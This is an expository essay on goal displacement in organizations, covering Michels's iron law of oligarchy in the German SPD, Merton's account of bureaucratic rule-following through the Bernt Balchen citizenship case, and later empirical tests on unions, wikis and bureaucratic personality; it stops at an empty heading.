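# Goal displacement in organizations and Langdon Winner's idea of reverse adaptation

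## Means, ends and measures in organizations

Goal displacement occurs when people come to value and pursue a means as an end in itself. For example, a welfare office might introduce a form to speed up payments, but ten years later its clerks might delay payments because a line on the form is blank. The term comes from the sociology of organizations, which studies government agencies, political parties, unions, hospitals, charities and firms.

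In 1911, the German sociologist Robert Michels tried to explain why socialist parties and trade unions that stood for equality came to be controlled by a few leaders. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that a small group of leaders comes to rule every large organization, and he thought that their concern for the organization then gradually weakens its programme. In a 1940 article, later reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that the discipline that makes a bureaucracy reliable can also make officials so attached to the rules that following them becomes the purpose of the job. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined what people mean when they say that technology has slipped out of human control. Part of his answer was reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to match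 the character of the available means.

### Weber's model of bureaucracy

Merton started from the account of bureaucracy by Max Weber (1864–1920), the German sociologist who wrote *Economy and Society*. Weber used "bureaucracy" as a neutral term for a particular, historically unusual way of organizing work. He pointed out in *Bureaucracy* (1921) that for most of history, rulers conducted important business through personal trustees, companions and court servants, whose powers nobody had precisely defined.

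A bureaucracy replaces these people with offices. In the chapter that *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints from the 1968 English translation, Weber describes offices that each have a fixed area of business, with duties and powers set by written rules. The offices form a hierarchy in which higher ones supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a decision to a higher office. Each office works from written documents, "the files", which it keeps. Officials have specialist training and work full time, whereas their predecessors often did the job on the side. They also follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. An agency with the power to regulate a matter must do so through such rules, not through separate commands or favours for each case.

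A superior appoints the official for his qualifications. His salary depends on his rank and perhaps his length of service, not on how much work he does, and he receives a pension when he retires. He normally holds his position for life and expects to be promoted. He owns neither the equipment nor the money he works with. Unlike a vassal, he owes his loyalty to the purpose of the office rather than to a person. On paper, then, serving that purpose is central to his duty, which makes it more surprising that officials lose sight of it.

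Weber thought this arrangement superior, for purely technical reasons, to government by local notables, who served as an honorary sideline, and by boards of colleagues, who had to bargain over decisions. Both were slower and less precise. At a conference in Vienna, Weber (1909), in *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"*, compared its advantage with that of machine tools over manual work. He admitted that paid officials usually cost the treasury more than notables do, but he also counted the losses that delay and imprecision caused the public. He valued calculability most. If officials decide by known rules and "without regard for persons", a merchant can predict their decisions, and the modern market economy depends on that predictability.

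In *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, the American sociologist Peter Blau explains why these features go together by reconstructing Weber's reasoning as a chain of problems and remedies. Large and complicated tasks call for a division of labour among experts. Divided work needs coordinating, so the organization acquires a hierarchy and an administrative staff. Superiors cannot watch everyone, and close supervision causes friction, so rules replace most direct supervision. Rules still leave room for temper and favouritism, so staff are expected to be impersonal and detached. Detachment and discipline may alienate them, so the organization offers secure careers to compensate them and keep them loyal.

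Sager and Rosser (2021) argue in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that Weber did not believe real offices worked like his model. The model is an "ideal type", a deliberately one-sided construct that researchers can compare with an actual office to see where the office differs. Weber himself called such a construct a utopia. On their reading, it is neither a description of bureaucracy nor advice on how to run one. Blau found it unclear whether Weber meant to say what a large organization should be like or what existing ones typically are. For the study of goal displacement, it is enough that the model is a clear statement of what rules, files and careers are for, because without one nobody could say that they had stopped serving their purpose.

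Weber twice came close to the subject but did not pursue it. In a parenthesis, he conceded that the bureaucratic apparatus creates obstacles to handling each case in the way that suits it best, but added that the matter did not belong in that context. Merton criticized him for this, complaining that he had attended almost exclusively to what bureaucracy attains. Later in the same chapter, Weber observed that all officials share an interest in keeping the apparatus going. He wrote that it will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying enemy need only change the top officials and the rest carry on. The means can therefore outlive the ends they were built for. Weber took this as evidence of how hard a bureaucracy is to destroy and did not ask what becomes of the original purpose.

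### Means and ends, official and operative

An end is what someone wants for its own sake, and a means is whatever they do or use to get it. The distinction is relative. Charles Perrow, the American sociologist who wrote the part on goals in the survey by Blau and colleagues, points out that any end can be a means to some further end, so a researcher can start the analysis at any level. His example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that moved from polio alone to a range of diseases. This can be called goal succession, in which an organization openly replaces a goal that has been reached or has lapsed with a new one. But if the goal had always been research on disease, the preservation of the charity, or (a thought Perrow takes from Michels) the prestige and power of its top executives, then only the means changed.

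Hierarchy makes it even harder to tell means from ends. Blau reports the view of Herbert Simon, a theorist of administrative decisions, that superiors set each official's ends and let the official choose among means. A clerk's end is therefore, by design, a means for the head of the agency. A clerk who sees her job as getting the forms right is doing what the organization asks, not displacing its goals. A rough test for goal displacement is whether she and her superiors carry on as usual when getting a form right defeats the form's purpose. If they notice the problem and make an exception or change the form, getting it right is still a means. This test avoids treating all rule-following as goal displacement.

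Identifying goal displacement also requires a way to tell what an organization's ends are, and asking its leaders is not enough. In 1961, Perrow complained that sociologists had produced comparatively few studies of organizations' goals, and blamed this partly on an over-rationalistic point of view. He proposed separating official goals, the purposes an organization states publicly, from operative goals, the ones it is actually pursuing, judging by its decisions.

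Teaching is one of a university's official goals. Yet Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated version of a 1975 management article, observes that universities reward professors almost entirely for research and publications. Good teaching earns a few people a prize with little money attached, and universities rarely penalize bad teaching. Applicants can read the official goal in the prospectus, but a young lecturer would probably learn the operative one within a year by watching which colleagues got promoted.

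Official goals are "purposely vague and general", in Perrow's words, quoted by Kerr, which allows people who disagree about priorities to support the same institution. According to UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a sociology course page, official goals supply legitimacy, while operative goals guide decisions and provide the criteria of performance. The two can diverge without anyone announcing it. Perrow found this in a general hospital where control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. Official statements changed only gradually, while the hospital turned from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class patients, Jewish and gentile, and gave more weight to research relative to teaching.

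A gap between official and operative goals does not prove goal displacement, because the organization may never have pursued its official goal. Kerr discusses this possibility under the heading of hypocrisy, where the people who hand out the rewards are getting the behaviour they want, whatever they say. Showing displacement requires evidence that the official goal once guided decisions and later stopped doing so, and many accusations of displacement lack this evidence.

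### What can take the place of an end

In the cases that follow, a rule, the organization's own survival, or a measure takes the place of the end. Michels, Merton and Winner do not use this division, which serves only to sort the cases. A single organization can easily show more than one kind of replacement.

Merton wrote about rules. To the public, an official who applies a rule where it plainly defeats its purpose seems to have let the rule replace the end. Weber's model gives some reason for caution, because general rules also protect people from privilege, and an office that makes an exception for one sympathetic applicant has to explain itself to the next. Perrow, more sceptical than most of his colleagues, thought that many of the standard examples of goal displacement had nothing to do with goals and instead showed inflexible or badly chosen means, or a researcher's unrealistic standards.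 Many organizations would also fall into disorder if employees could discard the rules and act on their own partial view of the organization's purpose. These objections are fair, but they don't cover the official who knows what a rule is for, sees that it is failing, and defends it anyway.

Putting survival first is closer to the displacement Michels described. The Townsend organization, an American group that promoted the interests of older people, began with political action. When it declined, its leaders went along with a shift towards recreation. Members still had each other's company, once a by-product of their politics, but did little political work. Perrow contrasts this with the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol and won national prohibition only briefly. It could have revived its older and broader welfare aims but chose not to. Perrow thought in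 the 1960s that the organization seemed to be dying because it had kept its ideological purity. Its case is evidence against the claim that leaders always put their organization's existence first.

A measure takes the place of an end through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an aim that is hard to measure. School grades are a familiar example. They exist to help teachers pass knowledge to students, but graduate schools, employers and parents look at the grades. As Kerr notes, students therefore turn to files of old examinations and to services that write their papers for them.

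In his example, a large American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little wrote in, but those who received too much generally kept quiet. The doctor's statement often left it unclear which of two operations the patient had undergone, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, on which the company also judged staff. New employees in several sections soon learned the local saying "When in doubt, pay it out!", a practice that could keep complaints low while the company overpaid.

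Kerr calls this behaviour goal displacement too, which stretches the term somewhat. Merton's officials are proud of their rules and resent anyone who tampers with them. It is hard to imagine a claims clerk feeling that way about a low count of complaint letters. The clerks did what made them look good, so the measure came to govern their conduct even though they never grew attached to it. Economists have a related idea in Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The law applies regardless of what people value. Whether people believe in the substitute or merely respond to it matters because belief is likely to outlast a change in the rewards.

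The cases bear on two questions. The first is whether Winner took the idea of reverse adaptation, which he published in 1977, from the sociology of bureaucracy. It looks much like Merton's displacement of goals, which Blau thought was already implicit in Michels's work of 1911, but resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, and Winner may have reached the idea another way. The second question is what the sociology of Michels and Merton predicts for a school or firm where AI produces the scores. They explained displacement by the careers, loyalties and interests of the people inside an organization, and they wrote when people also did the judging.

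## Michels and the German Social Democratic Party

Before the First World War, the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) was the largest and richest socialist party in the world. It won about a third of the vote in the national election of 1912. Its leaders claimed to run it democratically and promised to run the German state the same way. Michels set out to show that the claim was false. He knew the party well, since he was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). He stood for parliament in a rural district near the university town of Marburg and won 8.5% of the vote, according to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020).

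Michels was an unusual member, since he leaned towards syndicalism, a movement stronger in France and Italy that put its hopes in unions and strikes rather than in parliament. According to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, his political life makes more sense as a syndicalist's than as a disappointed democrat's. He complained that the party had lost sight of its purpose, which he took to be revolution.

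### Why members need leaders

Michels thought that workers had to organize despite the dangers of organization. *Oligarchy* (1970), abridged from the English edition of his book, starts with the single worker, who is defenceless against an employer. Workers have numbers on their side, but numbers help only if people act together, so Michels calls organization "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong".

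The trouble begins with an organization's size. Ten thousand members cannot meet regularly in one place, hear one speaker, or settle every dispute together, so they appoint delegates. At first they strictly limit the delegates' power. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and he could not open wage negotiations without written authority signed by every member. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that any of them could learn bookkeeping and take over the leadership. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

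These safeguards work only while the job is simple enough for anyone to do. As the work grew more complicated, delegates had to speak well, write letters and know the law, and the labour movement began to train them. The SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students that Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work. He noticed that those who had to go back tended to resent the party for it. By training the competent staff it needed, the party also created a group of people who hoped to make a career in it.

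Party work also became a salaried job. In the party's early days, local representatives kept their ordinary trades and received little or nothing for their party work. By the time Michels wrote, full-time officials had mostly replaced them. Unlike the earlier representatives, these officials would have to find another living if they lost their positions.

### How leaders stay in office

Officials knew more about the party's business than anyone else. Members could once check the accounts themselves, but in a large party they had to rely on summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry. Control of the funds also gave officials patronage, which New World Encyclopedia's *Robert Michels* defines as the power to appoint people to paid jobs. Ambitious members therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with officials they might otherwise have criticized.

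The leaders also controlled the party's own newspapers. Michels describes them pushing rebellious colleagues to give up independent journals and publish only in the official ones. He thought the SPD banned writing for capitalist newspapers partly for the same reason. In meetings, the leaders used the skills they had learned in parliament to interpret rules, time motions, and word questions so that a hostile majority voted their way. In a number of German districts, they took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and the members rarely objected.

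Michels pictured the party as a series of shrinking layers. Enrolled members amounted to between a tenth and a thirtieth of the party's voters, fewer still came to meetings, and the executive committee had about half a dozen people. Most members were therefore not present to object to the leaders' decisions, and Michels believed the majority was glad to have someone else look after its affairs. Many also felt grateful to the older leaders, who had lived through the years when the state enforced its anti-socialist laws.

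All this made leaders hard to replace, and the leaders knew it. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned because they disagreed with the rank and file about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. The deputies had appeared to submit to the members' judgement, but resigning strengthened their position.

Michels may have exaggerated how docile members were. Drochon cites research on the Marburg branch, which consisted mainly of artisans and independent craftsmen. It included many printing workers, who tended to defer to university men like Michels. Weber, Michels's mentor, told him that industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant.

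### When the party becomes an end

The argument so far concerns who makes the party's decisions. Michels also claimed that these decision-makers come to put the party's survival ahead of the revolution. This second claim is the one about goal displacement, and it needs its own evidence.

In discussing the conservative basis of organization, Michels wrote that "political organisation leads to power. But power is always conservative". Drochon explains that Michels thought officials depended on the party for their living and so came to treat it as an end in itself. Michels put this most clearly when he wrote that the party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself", but he was discussing the First World War. *Political parties* (Michels, 1915), the first English edition, included a chapter on party life in wartime that he wrote specially for it.

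The SPD recruited most of its officials from the working class and a smaller number from the educated middle class. A party salary gave a former factory worker roughly the position of a small shopkeeper, and his children had a fairly middle-class upbringing. If the party provoked the state into suppressing it, he stood to lose more than ordinary members did, so he had good reason to judge each policy by the risk to the party. Leaders could reason this way in good faith, and on Drochon's reading, Michels believed they had the best of intentions.

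Michels also records reasoning unrelated to salaries. Even the party's most radical wing accepted the loss of internal democracy because, they said, organization was the only means of reaching socialism. The radicals concluded that the organization itself contained the party's revolutionary content, and that they should not sacrifice it for democratic forms. This argument has some merit, because a party that no longer exists cannot bring about socialism. But people who accept it can justify almost any compromise that keeps the party safe, without ever having to admit that their aim has changed.

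Displacement follows from oligarchy only if we assume that the leaders want something different from what the members want, that what they want is the safety of the party, and that protecting the party gets in the way of its aims. Weber questioned these assumptions in December 1910, in a letter thanking Michels for an advance copy of the book. He objected that power is not always conservative, since the directors of industrial trusts had a revolutionary effect and so did the Jacobins, the radicals of the French Revolution.

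The Bolsheviks later provided an even better example. A small group of professional revolutionaries led a much larger movement and was more radical than many of the people it led. In the preface to his second German edition (1925), Michels replied that Bolshevism was not a democratic movement. That may put it outside the scope of his law, but it still shows that rule by a few does not have to make a party cautious.

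Weber's other objection was that domination runs in both directions. A shoemaker has power over his customer because he knows how to make shoes, but the customer also has power over him by paying for them. Party members likewise paid dues, voted and joined in debates, so officials had to take some notice of them. Several of the scholars Drochon draws on argue that most members wanted better living conditions more than a revolution. If they are right, the leaders who turned to reform were doing what most members wanted.

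This is a serious problem for the displacement claim. Michels had accepted Marx's view that the working class was revolutionary, so a cautious leadership looked to him like a betrayal. But a member who had joined for shorter hours and better housing had no revolutionary goal to lose. For such a member, revolution was one of the party's official goals and perhaps never an operative one. Members can also favour caution without any push from the leaders if they value what the organization already gives them.

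### The vote for war credits

On 4 August 1914, the SPD's deputies voted for war credits, the loans that the German government needed to fight the First World War, although their ideology should have led them to oppose the war. In the wartime chapter, Michels explained that socialist parties depended on the national framework for their existence and so could not resist the state when it acted with determination. This explanation fits the facts, but he wrote it after the vote. The 1911 book supports only the looser prediction that leaders would avoid putting the organization at risk.

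Fear of suppression was a real consideration, and it fits Michels's argument best. But many German socialists also believed that their country was defending itself against tsarist Russia, which they regarded as the most reactionary power in Europe. A deputy who voted for the war credits for that reason thought he was serving a socialist aim. Others worried that their voters supported the war and would desert a party that opposed it. In that case the leaders were following the rank and file, which is hardly oligarchy, even if they did so to save the party. Weber's view of the SPD suggests another explanation. He expected bureaucracy and practical reform to draw the party and its members into the German political system, and people who have a place in a state are more likely to defend it.

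A comparison with France weakens Michels's explanation further. Michels considered the German party exceptionally solid compared with every other socialist party. If that solidity had led it to vote for war credits, looser parties should have been more willing to resist. Yet the French socialists, whose party he thought much less bureaucratic, also supported war credits in August 1914. The Italian socialists opposed the war, as he might have expected, but their decision was easier because Italy was neutral in 1914 and entered by choice the following year.

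The best evidence for displacement comes from the day before the vote, when the SPD deputies met in private and decided by 78 to 14 to support the credits. None of the fourteen voted against them in parliament. Hugo Haase, a party chairman who had argued against the credits, read out the declaration in favour. The 78 may have had any of the motives above, but the minority thought the decision was wrong and went along with it for the sake of party unity. Even they could have told themselves that socialism would need a united party after the war. The party still split over the war in 1917.

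### Tests on printers, wikis and union branches

Michels had an explanation for most cases that seemed to contradict his theory. When miners in the Ruhr went on strike in 1905 against the wishes of their union leaders, he said the men had misunderstood, because the leaders had threatened a strike so often that they seemed to approve of one. When old leaders gave way to the members, he thought they were trying to head off younger rivals. He may have been right both times, but if obedience and revolt both count as evidence of the leaders' power, it is hard to say what would count against it. Later researchers therefore had to decide what a democratic organization would look like before they could test his theory.

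In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two lasting parties regularly replaced each other in office. They took competition for office as their sign of democracy and attributed it in this union partly to the printers' trade. Printers earned good wages, so a defeated officer could return to the shop without losing much income or standing. Printers also worked odd hours and spent much of their free time together, which gave them a social life that the union's leaders did not control.

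One such union is enough to refute the claim that every large organization becomes an oligarchy. It does not show how common the exceptions are, and the researchers had picked this union because it was so unusual. Their explanation still supports one step in Michels's argument, since it suggests that leaders cling to office when leaving it would mean losing their way of life. It does not show whether the printers' union kept to its original aims.

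Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, ran a much larger test on 683 of the largest wikis (websites that volunteers write and edit together) hosted by the company Wikia, using the full record of edits from 2004 to April 2010. They focused on administrators, the users who can delete pages and block other people. They tested three predictions about what happens as a wiki gains contributors: it becomes less likely to appoint new administrators, its existing administrators do more of the administrative work, and those administrators undo more edits by experienced contributors.

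The results supported all three. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors (about 2.7 times as many people, if the logarithm is natural), the odds of adding an administrator were 19% lower. A 1% rise in the number of accounts went with an estimated 3% more administrative contributions by administrators, allowing for total administrative activity, and 5% more reversals of experienced editors' work, allowing for the total amount of experienced editing. These are averages, and some of the wikis were noticeably more democratic than others.

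Most of the causes Michels gave for oligarchy were missing from the wikis. Contributors don't have to meet in one place, and they work unpaid. Shaw and Hill point out that a wiki can have any number of administrators at no material cost. Power still became more concentrated as the wikis grew, so either oligarchy doesn't require Michels's technical causes or something else can have the same effect.

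The evidence on displacement is weaker. Shaw and Hill treat a reversed edit as a sign that the administrator and the contributor disagree about what the site should contain, which seems fair. But an administrator who deletes a paragraph may be defending the wiki's original purpose against someone who wants to change it. To confirm Michels's claim, a researcher would need to show that administrators protected the wiki at the expense of its purpose.

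*Breaking the iron law of oligarchy* (Voss and Sherman, 2000) came closer to testing displacement. Scholars had long treated American unions as a standard example of the conservatism Michels described. Many local branches concentrated on negotiating contracts and handling members' grievances, and did little to recruit new workers or build a wider movement. In the 1990s some of them changed course. To find out why, Voss and Sherman studied fourteen branches of three unions in northern California and interviewed 29 organizers and officials.

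To decide whether a branch had really changed, they compared the number of staff who recruited workers with the number who serviced existing contracts. They also examined its training programmes and whether it used newer tactics, such as public campaigns against companies and alliances with community groups. Voss (2013), in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, reports that a third of the branches had made the change. In the others, staff often feared for their power or jobs, as Michels would have expected. But members also resisted, because they were used to the union's service and did not much like the idea of civil disobedience.

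In the branches that changed, a crisis brought in new leaders, some of the staff had experience in other social movements, and the parent union supplied money and trained organizers. At least half the staff in these branches had come from outside the membership. In some of them, the parent union took control and installed leaders committed to recruiting.

That last detail is evidence against the view that oligarchy and displacement always go together, because officials at the top overrode a branch's own government and the branch took on broader aims as a result. The study is small, and all three parent unions were already pushing for change, so the proportion of successes may be unusually high. Still, it shows that an organization can recover from this kind of conservatism, and that more internal democracy is not always the way to do it.

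### Law or tendency

Michels's best-known sentence in English is "Who says organization, says oligarchy". Drochon, citing earlier work on the text, notes that the German original is milder and refers to a tendency towards oligarchy. He also repeats a suggestion that the iron law should be a "bronze" one. Lipset's deeper objection was that Michels counted any separation between leaders and followers as a failure of democracy. On that definition, no large organization could be democratic, whatever a study of it found.

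Recent writers mostly accept that organizations tend toward oligarchy but doubt that this is a law. Jacobin grants that professional functionaries tend to dominate large parties. The evidence from online projects is mixed. Konieczny's study of Wikipedia, which appeared before Shaw and Hill's, found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) treats it as unclear whether open-source software projects, where volunteers write code that anyone may use, develop conventional power structures.

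The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner objected on different grounds. He argued that pressure for democracy also keeps coming back, so it is odd to call only the drift towards oligarchy a law. Michels had partly conceded this near the end of his book, where he compared democratic movements to waves that always break on the same shoal and are always renewed. He also wrote that oligarchy could be limited by competition between parties and by better education, which helps people criticize their leaders. He cut the list of these remedies from the 1925 edition, by which time he had turned to Italian Fascism.

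## Merton and the case of Bernt Balchen

The party officials Michels described stood to lose their living if the state suppressed the party. Merton's 1940 article, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, is about why officials whose jobs are safe can also lose sight of what their work is for. He argued that the discipline an office needs to work well tends to go further than the work requires.

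Merton's best-known example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd on the first flight over the South Pole in November 1929. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. The law required five years' continuous residence, and the naturalization bureau, then part of the Department of Labor, held that his time in Antarctica had interrupted it. He had travelled on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a base called Little America in a region that Americans had explored and occupied. The bureau said it could not treat Little America as American soil because that would mean taking a position on an international question outside its authority.

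Merton took the story from a *Chicago Tribune* report of June 1931, which the legal scholar Thurman Arnold had quoted in a book. Merton blamed Balchen's "pathetic plight" on the "bureaucratic virtuoso", an official who never forgets a rule and so cannot help many of the people who come to him.

### How the application ended

Merton's account ends with the refusal, but Balchen did become a citizen, probably within months. Swain (2024), in *Colonel Bernt Balchen*, gives the year as 1931 and adds that he became a captain in the US Army Air Force in 1941. So Balchen had probably been an American for about nine years when Merton's article appeared.

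Accounts differ on how he became a citizen. Sabo's *A Tribute to Bernt Balchen* (1999), a congressman's speech for the centenary of the pilot's birth, credits a special act of Congress in 1931. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Col. Bernt Balchen* also credits an act of that year. Parham and Spangler's *Bernt Balchen* (1996), the Library of Congress register of his papers, dates the special act to 1930, but then the bureau would have had no application to refuse in June 1931. In another account, he became a citizen before a federal judge in Hackensack, New Jersey, on 5 November 1931. That date is hard to reconcile with an act passed to overturn the refusal, because Congress did not sit between early March and early December of that year. Perhaps the bureau or a court reconsidered his residence, or perhaps one of the dates is wrong.

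The route matters to Merton's argument because it bears on who had the power to make an exception. Congress, not the bureau, set the residence rule. In a case from around 1930, Schoonmaker, a federal district judge, had to decide whether a thirteen-month absence broke an applicant's residence under an Act of Congress of 2 March 1929. A later court read a provision of this kind as making an absence of a year or more an absolute bar, whatever the reason. Byrd's expedition lasted from 1928 to 1930. If the officials had no power to overlook so long an absence, their refusal shows only that they obeyed Congress. The newspaper report contains no evidence that they had grown attached to the rule or forgotten its purpose.

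Merton partly allowed for this, since he introduced the case as one of strict respect for the limits of authority as well as literal adherence to rules. But those limits have their own purpose, because a clerk who decided which parts of Antarctica belonged to the United States would be making foreign policy. The case is a rather poor example of officials whose aims had changed, though it is a good example of a rule producing a silly result.

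### How discipline overshoots

Merton starts from the premise that an office handling thousands of cases needs its staff to act reliably, so that two clerks with the same papers reach the same decision. The office therefore requires strict devotion to the regulations. Superiors cannot check every decision, so it depends on its officials' feelings: a sense of duty, a keen awareness of the limits of their authority, and a willingness to do routine work methodically.

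Officials who are devoted to rules come to treat them as absolute, regarding them as right in themselves rather than as useful for some purpose. This usually makes no difference, because following the rule also serves its purpose. It causes trouble in cases that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee, such as an immigrant who leaves the country to fly for an American expedition. The purpose of a residence requirement is presumably to check that applicants have settled in the country. An official who remembered that purpose could at least ask whether Balchen had settled, and could refer the problem to someone with the power to solve it, but an official who regards the requirement as absolute sees no problem to refer. Merton argued that the same qualities that make an office efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases. Its members seldom fully realize this,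 because the rules have come to mean too much to them.

Merton used a comparison with a bridge to explain why devotion to rules turns into treating them as absolute. An engineer makes the supports stronger than the expected load requires, and an office likewise encourages stronger feelings about duty than the work needs, as a margin of safety. These feelings then shift from the organization's aims to the details of conduct that the rules prescribe, so that, in a phrase Merton quoted, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

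The comparison is helpful, but engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, whereas Merton offered no way to work out how much devotion an office needs. An observer can therefore call the devotion excessive only after a bad decision, which may have had other causes.

### Careers, colleagues and pride of craft

Weber had seen the official's secure career as a support for loyal service. Merton believed that it also made officials timid and conservative, because promotion by seniority, regular pay rises and a pension all reward conformity. An official who bends a rule has to answer personally if the decision turns out to be wrong, so it is safer to follow procedure.

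Promotion by seniority also removes much of the competition between colleagues. They come to feel that they share a common fate and defend their interests together, sometimes against the public or the politicians they serve. Merton described how they may retaliate against an elected superior who offends them, by withholding information so that he makes mistakes for which others blame him, or by bringing him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. This conduct differs from the devotion to rules described in the rest of the article because it is deliberate. These officials resemble Michels's party leaders more than the clerk who applies a residence requirement without regard to its purpose.

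Merton thought, though, that self-interest was too simple an explanation for all resistance to change. Officials also have a "pride of craft" in their established routines, and they particularly resent changes that outsiders impose. He found the same pride among the pickpockets in Edwin Sutherland's *The Professional Thief*, who enjoyed the difficult feat of picking a left front trouser pocket despite the added risk. In some offices, this attachment grows until officials defend a procedure as morally right rather than merely useful. Unlike the claims clerks in Kerr's insurance company, such officials would probably keep to the procedure even if the rewards changed.

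### Trained incapacity

Goal displacement concerns what officials value, and Merton also used Thorstein Veblen's older idea of "trained incapacity" to describe what they fail to notice. The American economist's phrase refers to a state in which a person's abilities work as blind spots. Merton illustrated it with an example from the critic Kenneth Burke. A farmer can teach chickens that the sound of a bell means food, then ring the same bell to gather them for slaughter. An official's training can fail in the same way if it prepared him for conditions that have since changed.

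However, the chickens still value the food rather than the bell, and are mistaken about how to get it. Trained incapacity can therefore make people behave rigidly even though their goals have not changed, and an outsider who sees only the behaviour may not be able to distinguish it from goal displacement. One way to find out is to explain to the official that the rule is defeating its purpose. If he had simply failed to see this, he should be glad to know and look for a way round the rule, but if the rule has become an end for him, he will defend the decision. Merton conflated the two ideas, which matters in practice because better training can help an official see when a rule is defeating its purpose but may do little to weaken his attachment to it.

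### An idea with many forerunners

Merton called goal displacement a familiar process, and in his eleventh footnote he listed people who had already observed it. The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had written of the "heterogony of ends", by which the unplanned effects of an action become new purposes. Weber had written of the paradox of consequences, in which the results of an action differ greatly from its intention. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell had remarked on the human animal's "infinite capacity for making ends of his means".

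Merton gave the most credit to the psychologist Gordon Allport, whose "functional autonomy of motives" describes how an activity taken up for one reason can become a motive in its own right. Allport's examples include a former sailor who still longs for the sea after he has stopped earning his living there. Merton noted that Allport had explained the psychology but had not considered which social arrangements encourage it. Merton meant his own article to fill this gap by pointing to the discipline, careers and group loyalties of an office. He later returned to means that become ends in his foreword to a book by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and in his remarks on citation counts.

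The footnote also shows why influence is hard to trace. By 1940, psychologists, sociologists and political scientists had all described means turning into ends, so a later writer who did the same could have got the idea from any of them or reached it independently.

### Ritualism

In *Social Structure and Anomie*, published two years before the article on bureaucracy, Merton (1938) made the same process part of a general theory of why people follow or break society's rules. He separated the goals a culture encourages from the means its institutions allow, and argued that either can receive too much emphasis. Where only the goal counts, people use whatever works. Football players secretly punch the other team's star, and university alumni secretly pay students whose talents are mostly athletic. As this spreads, people feel less bound by the rules, a condition sociologists call anomie. People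 who game a measure behave much like these players, since they want the score and care little how they get it.

At the other extreme are groups that have forgotten their original purposes and keep to the prescribed conduct almost obsessively. Merton gave the bureaucrat as an example, in a single sentence. He added in a footnote that such a group may have a "mythology" that makes its rituals still seem like means to an end, and that ritual has gone furthest when nobody feels the need for such a mythology. The German socialists who argued that their party organization contained the revolution may have had one. If so, asking people why they follow a rule is a weak test for goal displacement, because they may sincerely give a reason but keep following the rule even if that reason no longer held.

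The essay also uses "ritualism" for one of five ways in which an individual can respond to society's demands. The ritualist gives up the goal but keeps to the approved means. Merton traced this to the frustration of people who have thoroughly absorbed the rules but find success out of reach.

The ritualist resembles the official in Merton's 1940 essay, but the cause is different. The official's training and career are enough to make him treat rules as absolute, even if he has never been disappointed. The ritualist has also given up on his own success, whereas the official has lost sight of the purpose of his office. A clerk might stop hoping for promotion, and so be a ritualist in the earlier sense, yet still care whether deserving applicants get their papers.

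### Do bureaucracies make people rigid?

Merton's article contains no systematic data on officials. He ended it with questions for research, among them whether bureaucracies change people's personalities or select people whose personalities already suit the work. In *Bureaucratic Man* (1971), the American sociologist Melvin Kohn used interviews with about 3,100 employed men in the United States to study how bureaucratic work is related to values and habits of thought. He measured how bureaucratic a workplace was by its number of levels of supervision.

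Kohn found that men in the most bureaucratic workplaces were more self-directed in their values, more open to new experience and more flexible in their thinking than other men, contrary to the idea that bureaucracy produces rigid conformists. The differences were small but consistent. This may be partly because bureaucracies employ better-educated people, but Kohn attributed more of it to the conditions of the work, which was more complex, somewhat better paid and much more secure.

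The result on job security contradicts Merton most directly, because he had expected secure careers to make officials timid. An employee who is hard to dismiss may instead feel free to use his own judgement. Blau had similarly argued in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), after observing officials in two American government agencies, that ritualism came less from over-identifying with the rules than from insecurity in an official's relations with colleagues and superiors. On this account, officials cling to the rules because they fear blame, so more security should make them more flexible.

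Kohn's survey does not settle the matter, however. A workplace can have many levels of supervision and few rigid rules, or the reverse. His sample also covered far more than government officials, and he measured the men's general outlook, not what they did when a rule defeated its purpose. A man could value independent thinking and still have refused Balchen his papers. The survey is good evidence against the popular picture of the bureaucrat as a complete conformist, but Merton's narrower claim, that officials become attached to the particular rules they administer, could still be true.

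Barry Bozeman and Hal Rainey came closer to testing that claim in *Organizational Rules and the "Bureaucratic Personality"* (1998), where they compared managers in government and business. The business managers were more inclined to want additional rules. This counts against the idea that government work makes people fond of rules in general. However, managers who already have many rules may not want more, and people can dislike rules in general while defending the ones they know best. A more direct test would give officials some discretion in a case where the usual rule plainly fails, and then compare newcomers with long-serving staff. If Merton was right, the long-serving officials should use their discretion less, even when they run no risk by using it.

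### Simon's objection

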